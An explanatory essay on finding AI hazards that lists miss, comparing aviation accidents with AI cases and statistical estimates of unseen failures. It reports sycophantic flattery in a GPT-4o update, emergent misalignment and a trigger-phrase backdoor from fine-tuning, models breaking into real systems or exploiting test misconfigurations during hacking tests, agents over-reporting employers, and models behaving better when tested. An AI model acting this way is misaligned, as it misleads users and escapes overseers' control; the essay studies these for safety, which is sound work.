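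People had recommended ways to reduce this hazard, so it was known, and it belongs with the listed hazards whose controls failed. A database held evidence that the controls had been failing, at least partly, for years. "For years, no one listened," NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said in remarks carried by the television station KTVZ.

Before the accident, aircraft had come close to each other more than 15,000 times without colliding. The FAA's own rules for airlines suggest why it would have been too generous to conclude from this that visual separation was working. An airline whose monitoring reveals an ineffective control has to analyse the system again, even if there has been no accident. To apply that rule, someone must decide in advance how many close encounters count as a failing control, because otherwise each one that ends safely makes the next look more normal.

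Aviation has written procedures, trained analysts and bounded operations. In both aviation cases, the analysts or their colleagues had identified the hazard before the failure occurred.

### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began to withdraw the update after three days.

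OpenAI already knew about this hazard. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. The company's statement, as copied on Longterm Wiki, links to a section on the subject in a version dated 11 April, two weeks before the release. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, had also explained a likely cause. It found that people tend to prefer answers that match their own views, so training on their preferences can make a model more sycophantic.

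In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described the checks that the update went through.

| Check | What happened | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results were generally good | None of those used to approve a release tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on trials by expert staff | Some testers thought the model felt "slightly off" | Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and the test scores were good |
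| Safety tests | OpenAI went ahead with the launch | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model | People may like being flattered |

The last check had a further weakness because OpenAI judged the trial using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, which the update had also given more weight in training. OpenAI thinks this extra weight helped to weaken another training signal that had been limiting sycophancy. If users rewarded flattery during training, they would probably reward it in the trial as well, so the check was likely to fail for the same reason as the model. Similarly, the false sensor reading in the 737 MAX both caused the hazard and weakened the control.

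OpenAI had made several other changes at the same time, including to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company suspects that the combination caused the problem. An assessor who studied the changes one at a time, as aviation's triggers might suggest, could have approved them all.

ChatGPT's flattery was mostly a listed hazard whose control failed, but OpenAI also got the context partly wrong. It said people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Flattery matters more when a user is thinking of stopping their medication than when they are planning a holiday.

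OpenAI responded well in some respects. Its staff recognised the problem within two days, and it replaced the model for all users about two days later, faster than any aircraft maker could replace a fleet. It also promised to block future launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if its only evidence is staff members' impressions. This rule is looser than the one for its list of dangerous capabilities, which includes only risks that tests can measure.

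### Bad code and hostile answers

The next case is the best example here of a hazard the lists missed, though it comes from an experiment, so nobody was harmed. It involves fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers let customers do this to adapt a model to their own work.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contain nothing about violence or politics. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers were hostile. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored.

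GPT-4o gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on a broader set they had fixed in advance. Other models, including the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, also showed the effect, though less strongly. The researchers tried several versions of the training data to find out what mattered in it.

| Version of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
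|---|---|
| Original model | None |
| Fine-tuned on flawed code | 20% |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | Almost none |
| Fine-tuned on flawed code that the user had requested for a security class | Almost none |
| Fine-tuned to write flawed code only after a trigger phrase, tested with the phrase | About 50% |
| The same model, tested without the phrase | Less than 0.1% |

In the version for the security class, the code was just as bad but the assistant was not deceiving anyone, so the model seems to have learned something more general from the deception than how to write flawed code. The trigger phrase is more worrying for anyone testing a model, because an assessor who did not know it would probably get misaligned answers to fewer than one in a thousand of these questions.

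Later work has begun to explain the effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. The changes on the training examples overlapped substantially with the changes on unrelated test questions, which is consistent with the training having altered something shared between them. They also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. A developer might eventually use this to screen a model for emergent misalignment, but only because Betley and colleagues had already identified the effect.

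The lists from before 2025 contained something close to this hazard. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, even when the customer means no harm. A careful developer might therefore have included an entry such as "fine-tuning makes the model more willing to help with harmful requests" in its register and tested for it. But Betley and colleagues' model still refused many harmful requests, unlike models fine-tuned to comply with them. It could have done fairly well on that test and still told a bored user to do something dangerous.

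The AI Risk Repository already included the general hazard of AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, but no list included the path from flawed code to hostile answers. A developer needs to know that path to decide what to test, so it is fairest to classify this hazard as absent.

### Security tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several AI models entered real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September and analysed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. CNN and *The Indian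 Express* reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents.

Most developers had listed cyberattacks as a dangerous capability long before this. Their lists mainly describe attackers who misuse a model, or a deployed model that acts against its users. The tests were supposed to reveal the hazard, and people do not readily think of a test as an operation with hazards of its own. But a hacking test has a purpose, staff, equipment and interfaces, so the five items in the FAA's system analysis fit it rather well. Under "interfaces", someone would have had to write down whether the test network was connected to the internet.

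OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes an earlier warning, from a security test in which part of the setup had failed to start. The model noticed another misconfigured part of the test environment and used it to get the answer by a route the testers had not intended. It stayed within the test environment and did no damage. An airline would call this a near miss and ask what the model could have reached if the misconfiguration had been somewhere else.

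The incidents are best classified as a listed hazard whose control, the separation between the test and the outside world, failed. The models' instructions also contributed. Telling a model that everything is simulated is reasonable when it is true, but it removes a reason for caution if the separation fails.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What existed beforehand | Type of miss | What might have caught it |
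|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | An entry in Boeing's hazard assessment, rated "major" | Wrong context | A simulator test with a faulty sensor and all its warnings |
| Reagan airport | Years of records and recommendations to reduce the risk | Control failed | A limit on close encounters that forced a review |
| GPT-4o update | A section of the Model Spec and published research | Control failed, partly wrong context | A test for sycophancy, or more weight on testers' doubts |
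| Emergent misalignment | Research on fine-tuning and a broad class in a catalogue | Absent | Unrelated questions after every fine-tuning |
| Security tests | Cyberattacks on capability lists and a near miss in 2024 | Control failed | A hazard analysis of the test itself |

Only one of the five hazards was absent from the lists, but these cases are too selective to estimate what share of hazards lists catch. All five are well documented and became known because something went wrong. The table omits hazards that somebody listed and controlled successfully, because they produce no accident report, and hazards that nobody has noticed yet.

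An invented example shows how far a sample of failures can mislead. Suppose a system has 1,000 hazards, of which 900 are on the list. Controls work for most of these, so 5% of the listed hazards cause an accident, compared with 40% of the unlisted ones:

listed: 900 × 0.05 = 45 accidents

unlisted: 100 × 0.40 = 40 accidents

Someone who studied only the accidents would find that 47% came from unlisted hazards, although only 10% of the hazards were unlisted. With different numbers, they could underestimate the share of unlisted hazards instead of overestimating it.

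The labels also depend on how broadly one reads the earlier documents. A critic who reads them generously can find a warning of nearly any accident, particularly in a catalogue of 1,700 entries. A defender of the developer could reply that no one can act on 1,700 warnings at once. The relevant warning stands out more in hindsight than it did at the time. The AI cases are also biased because they depend on what companies and researchers chose to publish, while the NTSB investigates whether or not an airline wants it to.

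The cases can establish something more modest, which is that each type of miss does happen, even in organisations that look for hazards seriously.

### Why people do not notice what is missing

Several people reviewed each of these systems before it failed, but an experiment suggests that people are bad at noticing what a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition, with more specific causes under each, and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Participants had to imagine 100 cases of a car failing to start and say how many belonged under each branch.

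Other participants saw the same diagram with three of the named branches removed. Cars still fail to start because of the ignition whether or not a diagram includes it, so these participants should have counted all failures from the missing branches under "all other problems". The average answers below are from participants who were not mechanics.

| Branch | Full diagram | Shorter diagram |
|---|---|---|
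| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Removed |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | Removed |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5.1% | Removed |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

The correct adjustment is simple to calculate:

7.8 + 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 = 46.8%

The participants assigned 14.0% to the last category, less than double its earlier share, when it should have grown sixfold. They assigned most of the missing cases to the remaining branches, so the battery's share rose from about a quarter to more than two-fifths. An incomplete list can therefore hide some problems and make the listed ones seem more important than they are.

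Experienced mechanics did better, but they increased "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have, even though they knew that cars have ignition systems. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject made smaller errors but still did not adjust fully.

Psychologists disagree about the reason. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations. People may overlook causes that do not come to mind easily. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, since a corroded battery cable could go under the battery or the starting system. Or they may trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. The paper concluded that the first, which psychologists call availability, posed the broadest threat.

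*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* offers a different explanation. People may start by dividing the total probability equally among the categories they see, then adjust too little for what they know. They would start at about 14% each for seven branches and 25% each for four. The layout of a form would therefore affect the answer even when nobody has forgotten anything. Even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible to this effect. If a register had 30 named hazards and a single row for "other", people would give that row very little weight.

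A reasonable objection to the 1978 experiment is that nobody compared the estimates with records of why cars actually fail to start. People tend to give a category a larger total when they see it divided into parts, so the full diagram may have made them overestimate some causes. The experiment shows that the two sets of answers are inconsistent, but not which is closer to the truth. The inconsistency is still a problem for hazard identification, because reviewers' sense of how much is missing depends on the list in front of them.

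The problem is worse when reviewers have no independent knowledge. In *Risk*, a later guide to controversies over risk, Fischhoff observes that patients rarely ask a doctor which side effects of a drug the doctor has not mentioned, though they always could. He suggests consulting experts from very different backgrounds, but warns that all the available experts may share a blind spot. He also recommends checklists, which can help people use what they know and admit what they have left out, though they cannot supply knowledge people lack.

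A mechanic can check the diagram against years of experience with cars. Someone reviewing a hazard register for a new AI model has much less experience to draw on, because few people have seen the model in use. They may know of a few earlier models, but those had different abilities and customers. The register itself may be the most detailed description of the model's hazards they ever see.

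## Searching for unlisted hazards and estimating how many remain

Reviewers rarely notice what a hazard register leaves out, so new entries usually have to come from outside it. A developer can look for them in open-ended tests, in the way people use the model, and in reports of harm. A developer that also counts how often each failure turns up can use those counts to estimate roughly how much the search has missed.

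### Automated audits

An ordinary test checks for a failure that someone has already described. In an open-ended audit, the auditor is freer to follow up whatever looks odd. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates most of this work:

1. A person writes a short instruction, such as "see whether the model hides a mistake from its manager".
2. An auditor model invents a setting, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools that the tested model tries to use.
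3. A judge model scores each conversation for traits such as deception.
4. People read the conversations with the worst scores.

In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 instructions on 14 models. Some models, acting as agents in invented companies, tried to report their employers for wrongdoing even when the act was harmless, such as releasing clean water into the sea. Someone writing a hazard register could easily overlook this, because reporting wrongdoing sounds like good behaviour.

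Researchers can measure how much an audit misses by planting a flaw and seeing who finds it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to give answers that an automated scoring system would overrate, then asked four teams what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden aim, while the fourth, which lacked that access, did not. Anthropic later gave AI agents a similar task. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and combining the results of many agents raised this to 42%.

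Hazard analysis rarely produces figures like these, because analysts seldom know which hazards a system actually has. But people can plant only flaws they have thought of, so the figures may overstate the chance of finding other kinds. Most customers also have no more access to a model than the fourth team had.

Developers can also search the records of tests they have already run. Anthropic did this after learning that its models might have reached real computer systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff found that set while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter for signs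 of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

An audit can miss a hazard because the auditor never invents a setting that would reveal it, or because the judge has no score for it. The tested model may also realise it is being tested and behave better than usual. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than it believes.

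### Patterns in real use

Real users create settings that no auditor would think of, but a company cannot have its staff read millions of private conversations. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024), looks for patterns without showing anyone the conversations:

1. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
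3. A model writes a title and description for each group.
4. The system removes groups that contain too few people, then arranges the rest so that staff can browse them.

The method doesn't require anyone to name the uses beforehand. In a sample of one million conversations with Claude, the researchers found many about programming, as expected, but also some about interpreting dreams and preparing for disasters. They tested the method on about 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

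Clio also revealed a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. Each conversation looked harmless, so a filter that examined them one at a time would probably have missed the network. Comparing Clio's results with those of Anthropic's safety filters showed that the filters had wrongly flagged some job seekers' CVs and missed some harmful requests that involved translation.

The main weakness comes from the privacy protection in the fourth step. Suppose the system removes any group with fewer than 100 people, and one conversation in 100,000 involves a particular dangerous use. A sample of one million conversations would contain about ten of these, so the system would remove the group, even though the same use would occur 1,000 times a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.

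Most harm also begins after the conversation ends. Clio could show that people ask about drug doses, but not whether a patient took the wrong dose. A developer may have even less information about business customers, because their contracts can restrict what data it keeps or analyses.

### Incident databases

Incident databases start from reported harms. The largest public one is the AI Incident Database, where anyone can submit a news article or other report. Editors group reports about the same event, so 50 articles about it count as one incident. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.

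The rise could reflect more harm, wider use of AI or more journalists covering it. Readers can't tell which from the database, because it doesn't record how often people used AI without trouble. It is useful for learning that a type of failure has happened, but a poor guide to how often it happens.

The database also contains only harms that somebody noticed, connected to AI and made public. If a chatbot's bad advice injured 250 people a day, each injury might look like an ordinary medical mistake, and none might reach the database. The EU's Code of Practice asks providers to keep better records of their own. According to the European Commission's text, information about what led to a serious incident is often scattered and may be lost by the time anyone investigates. Providers therefore need to start recording it beforehand.

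Informal reports can also help. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) began with social media posts in which people showed new models failing at simple tasks. The researchers expanded these into 500 trial questions, sorted the skills involved into 23 types, and wrote new questions for each type. Developers can run the resulting test on every new model.

### Returning a finding to the register

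A finding improves safety only if someone acts on it. Suppose a developer analyzes real use and finds that some parents photograph medicine labels and ask how much to give a child. The hazard register already contains "the model states a wrong figure in a confident tone".

| Step | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Compare | Finds that the existing entry assumes typed questions from adults |
| Generalise | Adds "the model misreads a photographed label, and someone acts on the figure" |
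| Test | Measures errors on a varied set of label photographs, including blurred and curved ones |
| Control | Has the model repeat the figure it read and ask the user to check it |
| Reassess | Reopens other entries that assumed typed input, such as those on bills and meter readings |
| Monitor | Sets the number of new reports that will reopen the entry |

Like aviation's rules, the EU Code has triggers for a new assessment. Providers run quick tests at points they define in advance, such as when a model gains new users or affordances. They also monitor the model after release and take serious incidents into account. Depending on the results, they broaden or deepen the assessment, or repeat it in full. The parents' photographs could trigger this process without any change to the model, but only if the risk were large enough to count as systemic.

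Sometimes a finding matches a hazard that is already listed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed that summer's security-test incidents to poor operational security and two problems with the company's models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in documents about earlier models, so it needed to connect those entries to the tests it was running more than it needed new entries.

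### The chance that the next failure is new

Once a developer has collected failures, it can use the Good–Turing estimate to calculate how likely the next one is to be of a type it has never seen. The estimate is based on the number of types that have appeared exactly once. Alan Turing developed the idea during the Second World War, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose that a developer has 1,000 failure reports, and that 12 types of failure appear in one report each:

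chance that the next report shows a new type ≈ 12 ÷ 1,000 = 1.2%

This works because a report removed at random can be treated as the next to arrive. In 12 cases out of 1,000, it would be the only report of its type, so it would look new. If nearly every type has appeared many times, the search has probably found most of the common ones.

The estimate gives the chance of meeting a new type, and says little about how many types remain. That 1.2% could consist of 12 types that each cause one report in 1,000, or 12,000 types that each cause one in a million. The statistician Anne Chao proposed a lower limit that also uses the number of types seen exactly twice. If there are eight of those:

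types still unseen ≥ 12² ÷ (2 × 8) = 9

Both figures depend on how people sort the reports. An analyst who put all 12 rare failures under "false information" would reduce the Good–Turing estimate to zero without making the model any safer. Duplicate reports can also reduce it to zero. If two newspapers covered each failure and the developer counted articles rather than events, no type would appear only once.

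The calculation also gives every type the same importance, though a 1.2% chance of a new way to poison someone might be a reason to delay a release and the same chance of a new kind of spelling mistake is not.

### Comparing two teams' lists

Capture–recapture comes from counting animals. A biologist catches and marks some fish, returns them to a lake, then catches more and checks how many are marked. For hazards, two teams search the same system separately and compare their lists. Software engineers have used the method since the early 1990s to estimate how many faults remain in a program after inspection.

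Suppose that one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so one might assume that it found half of all of them:

estimated total = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

found so far = 40 + 30 − 20 = 50

estimated missing = 60 − 50 = 10

This estimate assumes that a hazard found by one team is no more or less likely to be found by the other. That is rarely true, because some hazards are easier to find than others, and people with similar training tend to miss the same ones. Suppose the system has 100 hazards, including 40 that neither team could recognise. The teams could still find 40 and 30 of the other 60, with 20 in common. The estimate would still be 10 missing hazards, when the true number is 50.

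Dividing the work between teams causes the opposite error, making the estimated total too high. If one team looked at misuse and the other at accidents, they might have only five hazards in common, and the formula would give a total of 240. Someone also has to decide whether two differently worded entries describe the same hazard. Stricter matching that reduced the overlap from 20 to 15 would raise the estimated number missing from 10 to 25.

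A developer that uses two AI models as its teams, since they are cheap and do not communicate with each other, has good reason not to treat them as independent reviewers. Kelly and colleagues found that models from different companies often fail the same questions. In one group of four similar questions about spatial relationships, 15 of 18 models failed the same one, which accounted for 78 of the group's 89 wrong answers. However, the researchers had chosen questions that models found difficult, and answering simple questions is a different skill from finding hazards.

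People and models may make a better pair. People in the study did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were much easier for people than for models. A person and a model may therefore be less likely to miss the same hazard, although nobody has shown this for hazard analysis.

Anthropic's searches of its test transcripts provide a very small example of the method. The July search found three incidents and the wider one found four, with three in common:

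(3 × 4) ÷ 3 = 4

The formula gives an estimate of zero missing incidents, but this may be too low. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it designed the wider search, and both searches relied on AI to recognise an incident, so neither would have found one that AI reviewers tend to overlook.

### What a clean record can rule out

Testers often run a model many times and see no failures at all. The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that such a result leaves plausible. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

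(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After three million trials without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million. If people used the model a billion times a day, there could be up to 1,000 failures a day at that rate. Ruling out more than one a day with the same confidence would take three billion trials without a failure.

A trial counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. If an automated judge catches only half of failures, the limit doubles to two in a million. Detectors can also stop working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report of the same name, mentions an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier, in a filter for chemical and biological misuse. A lack of alarms about the traffic the filter missed would not be evidence that the traffic was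 harmless.

The trials also have to resemble real use. A tester who didn't know the emergent misalignment model's trigger phrase could run millions of trials and set a low limit, but that limit would apply only to users who never typed the phrase.

### When the conditions change

All three estimates assume that the future will resemble the period the data came from. Unauthorised actions by AI models in security tests show how much conditions can matter. The figures in the first row come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which concerns tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

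| What people examined | Found | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's runs of one hacking test, with internet access | 9 of 43 runs | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's hacking tests in which models might have had internet access | 3 incidents in 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search, including training and tests unrelated to hacking | 4 incidents in 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

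The rows are not strictly comparable. The tests used different models, and AISI counted any unsanctioned action that affected real people or organisations, while Anthropic counted break-ins to real systems. Even so, the rate in the bottom row alone would have been a poor guide to what happened in AISI's test. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as it usually did at the time but no longer does.

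Customers can run the same model under different conditions, since many models let them choose how long the model reasons before answering. Kelly and colleagues measured how reliably GPT-6.2 Astra answered groups of simple questions, and its score fell from 92.4% at a very high setting to 74.3% at a low one. A developer that tested only the very high setting would have little evidence of how reliable the model is for customers who chose the low one to save money.

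New tools cause a similar problem. If a developer lets its model make payments, the 1,000 failure reports collected before the change will contain no payment errors, and the Good–Turing estimate will leave those errors out. The developer has to start a new count after a major change, when it has the least data. It can keep the old reports for parts of the system that stayed the same, though it may be hard to tell which parts those are.

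### Whether anyone uses these estimates

Engineers have applied all three methods to software or automated vehicles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the logic of the rule of three to calculate that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as US drivers, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

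*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts methods for counting species to automated software testing, in which a program tries huge numbers of inputs to find failures. The tester can then estimate the chance that the next input will reveal something new, and use that estimate to decide when to stop.

Nobody seems to have published a Good–Turing or capture–recapture estimate for the hazard register of a general-purpose AI model, partly because companies do not publish the full registers that outsiders would need for the calculation. A company could do it privately by having two teams search for hazards separately and keep their original lists. A joint review would cost less and let the teams build on each other's ideas, but it would not produce separate lists whose overlap the company could measure.

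### Forecasting rare behaviour

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing went wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from each trial. A model that refuses a dangerous request may have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering it, or one in a billion. Testers can sometimes calculate this chance directly, because a language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it might write.

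The researchers measured the chance of the behaviour on each question in a set and looked at the highest values. They found that the chance on the worst question, p, rises as the number of questions grows, with −log(−log p) increasing by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in questions.

| Questions | Chance of the behaviour on the worst question | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 9 million | 16 |
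| 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 55 | 4 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 7 | 2 |

In this example, −ln p halves at each step. A tester who tried 10,000 questions would almost certainly see no failures in the first 1,000 and might see none at all. But the trend suggests that among 100,000 questions from users, at least one would have a good chance of producing the behaviour.

Jones and colleagues forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power, and checked the forecasts on up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had used to make them. This is better than waiting for a failure. But the method requires the later questions to come from the same kind of source as the earlier ones, which may not be true when an attacker keeps adjusting a request. The tester also has to name a behaviour before measuring its probability, so the method can show that a listed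 hazard is more likely than it looked, but it can't estimate how many hazards are unlisted.

### What present tests can rule out

*Humanity's First Exam* shows that a model can get an excellent score and still perform unreliably. Kelly and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, wrote 544 questions in groups of four similar versions. They wanted tasks that people would find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked each of 18 models every question six times.

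The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their estimated rate of answering all four versions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in total, averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest rate, at 92.4%.

If Astra's mistakes had been scattered at random, its score would have been lower still. It was right 97.8% of the time on a single try:

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70%

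Its actual score was much higher because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. A tester who happens to ask one of those questions will find the mistake quickly, but other mistakes appear on only some attempts. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and the rest from questions it failed only sometimes.

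Six attempts reveal little about that second kind. For such a small number, the rule of three is too rough, but the exact calculation is easy:

1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%

A model that answers a question correctly six times in a row could still have a true failure rate as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Even a perfect score on all 3,264 attempts would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,100, and only for questions of this kind.

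The exam makes models look less reliable than they are in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. It also tests single answers without tools, so it does not cover agents. Still, its results would be useful to the developer in the medicine-label example. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. An AI judge rated 40% of the failures it examined as near misses, in which the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A parent is less likely to notice one wrong digit in a model's reading of a medicine label than an answer that makes no sense.

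The problem is harder for tests of dangerous behaviour, because a model might behave well only during tests. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, partly because the company thought it "very unlikely" that a model had severe misalignment that affected its behaviour in general and was still unknown to the company. It based this judgement on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

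In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

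The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR says no conclusions changed while the company checked it.

METR's reason for agreeing holds only while the models' abilities remain limited, and testers are finding those limits harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and the tests could not set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends from earlier models and on information from Anthropic. It said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit through testing alone.
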